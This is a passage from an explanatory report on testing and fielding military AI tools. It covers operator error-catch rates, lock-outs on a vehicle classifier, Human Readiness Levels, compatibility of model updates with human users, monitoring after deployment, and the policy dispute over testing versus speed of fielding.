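Supporters of early use can point to US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. Its chief data and AI officer said that engineers working beside operators built about 33 tools in the first two weeks of the Iran operation, each within 24 hours, and then revised them after feedback. About half remain in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) notes that all of this comes from one interview. Operators could find out within days whether a tool such as the summary of State Department cables helped them, and no test team would have thought of all these tasks in advance.

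Delaying the fielding of these tools also carries risk, since existing methods make errors too. At Minab, the outdated record was in a database that people maintained. Some targeting experts hope automated comparison with public maps could flag such errors for human review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, argues, however, that many claims about military AI's effectiveness remain untested and that errors can cascade into larger failures. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that introducing Maven's targeting made strikes more accurate or less harmful, although this finding concerns Maven's early years and not language models. Agents already in use may also be hard to track. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new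 target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an unnamed defence intelligence official described monitoring every agent's performance as a major challenge.

Feedback improves a tool only if operators notice its errors. Half of the Transportation Command's tools survived, which suggests that people found them useful, but a cable-summary tool could stay popular for a long time while leaving out one important cable in 50. Early use is easier to defend where an officer can compare the output with its source and reverse any action that follows. In targeting, operators may discover an error only after the strike, so their checks need testing before the tool is used. Connecting a tool to an agent after fielding can change which of these cases applies. If someone connects the cable-summary tool to a planning agent, its omissions can affect decisions that nobody considered when they approved it for early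 use.

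## Deciding whether to field, and reassessing after a model changes

Testing produces figures such as how many errors the vehicle classifier makes and how many of them analysts catch. An official then has to decide whether units may use the classifier. The official can realistically field it, field it with limits, return it for redesign or reject it, and each choice needs different evidence.

| Decision | What the tests have to show | Example with the classifier |
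|---|---|---|
| Field | Operators and system together meet the pass marks in every condition the unit expects | Analysts reject enough false labels in snow, at night and with two feeds |
| Field with limits | They meet the pass marks in some conditions or with some users, and operators can tell where the limit lies | They pass on clear ground and fail in snow |
| Return for redesign | They fail, and testers have found a cause that developers can remove | Analysts mistake a frozen video link for an empty road |
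| Reject | They fail and no affordable change would help, or the existing way of working is better | Analysts do better without the classifier, even after more practice |

Rejecting a system leaves the existing way of working in place, with its own errors. If unaided analysts at the end of a night shift may miss two armoured vehicles in ten, even a classifier that misses one in ten could be an improvement.

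Some results are too uncertain to justify a decision. In the earlier test, for example, all 12 analysts caught their first error, but the upper bound on their acceptance rate was still 22%. In such cases the official can order more testing, or field the classifier only if a second sensor confirms every possible target, which makes the unknown rate matter less.

### How a limit reaches the operator

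A limit on use works only if it changes what the operator does. Suppose analysts should not use the classifier's labels in snow. The team can write this in the manual, show a warning on the screen, or add a lock-out, where the software withholds labels when it detects snow.

A line in the manual takes almost no work to add, but the analyst has to remember it and judge whether a half-white field counts as snow. A warning on the screen doesn't rely on the analyst's memory, though people may stop noticing it if it appears throughout every winter shift. A lock-out needs no action from the analyst, but it depends on the software recognising snow.

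In the earlier example, the classifier got 40% of its labels wrong in snow. If the lock-out detects 90% of snowy images and misses the rest at random, it reduces the wrong labels on the screen from 400 to 40 per 1,000 snowy images. But analysts who know about the lock-out may assume that any label they can see is safe to use, so testers have to measure how many wrong labels analysts accept with the lock-out switched on.

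A lock-out can also remove help when a unit badly needs it, for instance when a convoy moves in a snowstorm and no second sensor is free. The team could let a senior analyst override the lock-out and have the software record each override. If the team limits who may use the system, the software could accept log-ins only from analysts who have passed the prediction test. Commanders also need to know about the limits, or they may press analysts for labels the analysts are not supposed to use.

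### When "the operator will catch it" counts as a safeguard

An untested assumption that operators would catch errors contributed to the Patriot and 737 MAX accidents. An official deciding whether to field a system should rely on operators to catch a given kind of error only to the extent that testers have measured them catching it in conditions like those of the job.

Suppose the classifier mislabels a crane truck once in every 2,000 vehicles, and a unit's analysts see 60,000 vehicles a month. They will see about 30 of these errors. In test runs with frequent errors, analysts caught 90%, which would leave three missed a month. But when a single error came late in a long run, only six of 12 analysts caught it. This lower catch rate is the better guide to performance in service, and it would leave 15 missed a month. Because only 12 analysts were tested, the true miss rate could be as high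 as about 75%, or 23 errors a month. If nobody has measured the catch rate, the official should assume that analysts will miss all 30.

### Human Readiness Levels

Officials who oversee many programmes have long used Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA created in the 1970s, to summarise how ready each system's technology is. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (ANSI/HFES 400-2021) adds a matching scale for whether a technology is ready for people to use.

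Levels 1 to 3 cover research and requirements, and levels 4 to 6 cover prototypes and simulations. At level 7, representative users test the final development system in an operational environment, across the full range of tasks. At level 8, they test the production version in the same way, which is the last chance to correct problems before fielding. At level 9, units use the system successfully while specialists continue to monitor how the people and the system perform.

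The human readiness level and the technology readiness level should rise together. In a draft of the standard, a human readiness level one below the technology level means medium risk for most of development, but high risk once the technology reaches level 7. A classifier at technology level 8 and human level 6 would carry very high risk. These ratings give a human-factors specialist a simple way to show a manager that the software is further along than the human-factors work.

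The Pentagon adopted the human readiness level standard in August 2025. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), engineering director Chris DeLuca says the department previously had no way to quantify this kind of maturity. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*, Congress had required the Pentagon to review the scale, and the Federal Aviation Administration is working out how to use it. The article also quotes an engineer who has applied the scale to four Army artillery software programmes and considers it a safety net. The Sandia article is a supporter's account, since Sandia's Judi See led the scale's development.

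The scale has several weaknesses as a test of whether to field an ML system. Specialists decide whether a system has met each level, and the levels do not include a required catch rate. A single number can also hide differences in performance between clear ground and snow. Level 7 calls for tests across the full range of uses, which nobody can list completely for a classifier. The scale rates the technology, not whether a particular crew is trained or rested.

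A human readiness level reached with one version of a model may not hold after retraining. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, recommend separate technical and human criteria at every level and a new assessment after each significant update. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as "significant" is subjective, and that an operator may grow complacent between assessments without anyone noticing. They illustrate the method on software that ranks maintenance jobs, but have no measurements showing that the method reduces human error. They also think the method may need fundamental changes for generative AI.

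*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues for a separate readiness framework for military AI, because technology readiness levels do not capture its unpredictable behaviour. Such a framework could add the missing criteria, but an official would still need the figures behind any rating for how often operators caught the system's errors. A human readiness level is therefore more useful for stopping a programme that has skipped its work with users than for approving one that has done that work.

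### When a better model makes the team worse

Suppose a model makes 100 errors per 1,000 outputs and operators accept 30% of them, or 30 errors. Developers retrain the model and cut its errors to 70 per 1,000, but these errors are unfamiliar and operators accept 60% of them, or 42. The model now makes 30% fewer errors, but operators accept 40% more of them than before in absolute number. The update reduces the number of accepted errors only if operators accept fewer than 30 of the 70 (about 43%).

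Bansal and colleagues tested this effect in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using the assembly-line game with the AI adviser Marvin. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For another, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly.

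The first group's performance improved. The second group had to learn a new pattern of errors, so it did worse than people whose Marvin had not changed, though its performance later stabilised. These workers got feedback after every round, so the dip could last much longer for analysts, who often get none.

The researchers also proposed a score for comparing two versions:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

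They trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets improved performance, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. At 40%, the new version failed on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. A 25-fold increase in data is a larger change than most updates, so these figures may exaggerate the usual problem.

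A high compatibility score can also be misleading. In the example above, the old version was right 900 times. If all 70 of the new version's errors fall among those 900 cases, compatibility is 830/900, or 92%, although users have never met any of these errors before. Bansal and colleagues' formula gives 0 only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right, although they write that the score is 0 when all errors are new. A team should therefore also calculate the share of the new version's errors that are new, which here is 100%.

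Developers can reduce the problem during retraining. The method adds an extra penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on examples the old version got right)

With λ = 1, such an error counts double. In the experiments, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly, while very high compatibility reduced it more. The penalty is applied to the training examples, so it cannot guarantee that the new version will handle familiar cases correctly in the field.

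Later research has tried to tailor model updates to individual users. In one test in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), eight variants of this approach changed the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by averages of −6% to +10%, with large differences between users. Tailored updates would be awkward for a military unit even if they worked well, since two analysts could get different labels for the same truck.

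Telling users about a change may be more practical. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how team performance drops after an update and gradually recovers, and argues that recovery takes longer when users do not know how the model has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which people often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse. A trust questionnaire could therefore miss the problem. Analysts should practise on examples of a new version's errors before it goes live, because they would not know what errors to look for from a notice that reads only "version 4 installed".

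### What to watch in service

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires program managers to plan for the period after deployment and state what will trigger new operational tests. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system's design or environment, and list measures that testers will re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change. Test organisations must help detect data drift (a gradual change in the inputs) promptly. They must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or safer mode.

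The manual does not list operators' habits among the things to monitor. However, it requires testers to support the evaluation of any change in operational effectiveness, which gives them grounds to include those habits. For the vehicle classifier, a plan might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| What may change | How to notice it | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Track weather, camera type and the share of unfamiliar images | Snow rises from 5% to 20% of images, or the drones get a new camera |
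| Acceptance | Log which labels analysts accept and how long they look | Acceptance rises by ten percentage points although the model and the roads are the same |
| Workarounds | Watch shifts and talk to analysts | Commanders read labels off a shared screen before analysts have checked them |
| Manual skill | Hold a session without the classifier every three months | Unaided accuracy falls from 80% to below 75% |
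| Version | Keep a record of releases | Developers retrain the model or change its thresholds |

A higher acceptance rate may mean that analysts have become careless, or that more of the labels are right. To find out which, the unit can have analysts check labels on recorded clips once a month, with some errors deliberately added. It should not add errors to a live feed, because a false "armoured vehicle" label could reach a commander who acts on it.

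Manual skill matters most when the classifier fails. If the "safer mode" means that analysts search the road themselves, it is safe only if they can still do so. The unit should also treat a return to an earlier version as another update, because analysts who have spent three months learning where version 4 goes wrong will face version 3's errors again, and new analysts will never have seen them.

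Repeating the full operational test after every update would take too long, so testers can first run both versions on the same independent images and pick out the ones that only the new version gets wrong. In the update example, these are 70 images out of 1,000. Testers then show analysts some of these images mixed with correctly labelled ones. If the analysts accept well under 43% of the errors, the update probably helps. The manual already tells test organisations to automate such comparisons as far as possible. Testers need a larger test if the update changes the analyst's task or if the unit starts using the classifier in a new area.

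### The dispute over testing and speed

This work takes time and staff. Secretary Hegseth justified his May 2025 cut to the independent operational-test office by saying that some of its functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that it would weaken oversight. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the department pressed for faster adoption and treated moving too slowly as the greater risk.

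Supporters of faster fielding can point to real obstacles. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie study that uses autonomous drones as its main case, lists testing and evaluation requirements among eight bottlenecks. If an enemy changes its drones every few weeks, a system approved after a year of testing may have been tested against a threat that no longer exists.

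Critics reply that mistakes become harder to correct once a service has bought a system and organised units around it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that automation bias and short decision times turn human supervision into rubber-stamping. That claim is too sweeping, since the West Point cadets resisted most wrong advice, but it is a good reason to measure how often operators catch errors before relying on them to do so. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* that, without standard safety benchmarks, the department may buy models that perform poorly and then pay to revise the contracts.

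Two months before the staff cut, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed ways to make testing both faster and better. In CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not overlook any. He wants operators to work with developers from early on, and he wants programme offices, testers and operators to keep revising performance measures together. He proposes shared simulation tools so that each programme does not have to build its own. He also suggests adapting safety rules for tests of uncrewed systems, where a failure puts fewer lives at risk.

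Several of these proposals would save time without lowering the standard of evidence. But testers need time to join a programme early and stay in touch with it, so the staff cut makes the proposals harder to carry out. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, the operational-test office, DOT&E, assessed its own evaluations as timely, rigorous and independent, as before. The official who signed the report was performing the duties of director but did not hold the post.

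The harm from releasing an updated model too soon can sometimes be compared directly with the harm from delaying it. Suppose a unit handles 10,000 outputs a week, so 300 errors get through each week with the old model in the update example. If developers release the new model immediately and the share of its errors that analysts accept falls steadily from 60% to 30% over ten weeks, 3,150 errors get through in that period, compared with 3,000 for the old model. If developers instead keep the old model for one more week while analysts practise with the new one, and analysts accept 30% of the new model's errors from the first day of use, the ten-week total is 300 + 9 × 210 = 2,190. Under these assumptions, a short delay for practice is clearly worthwhile, but a delay of more than about 12 weeks lets through more errors than immediate release.
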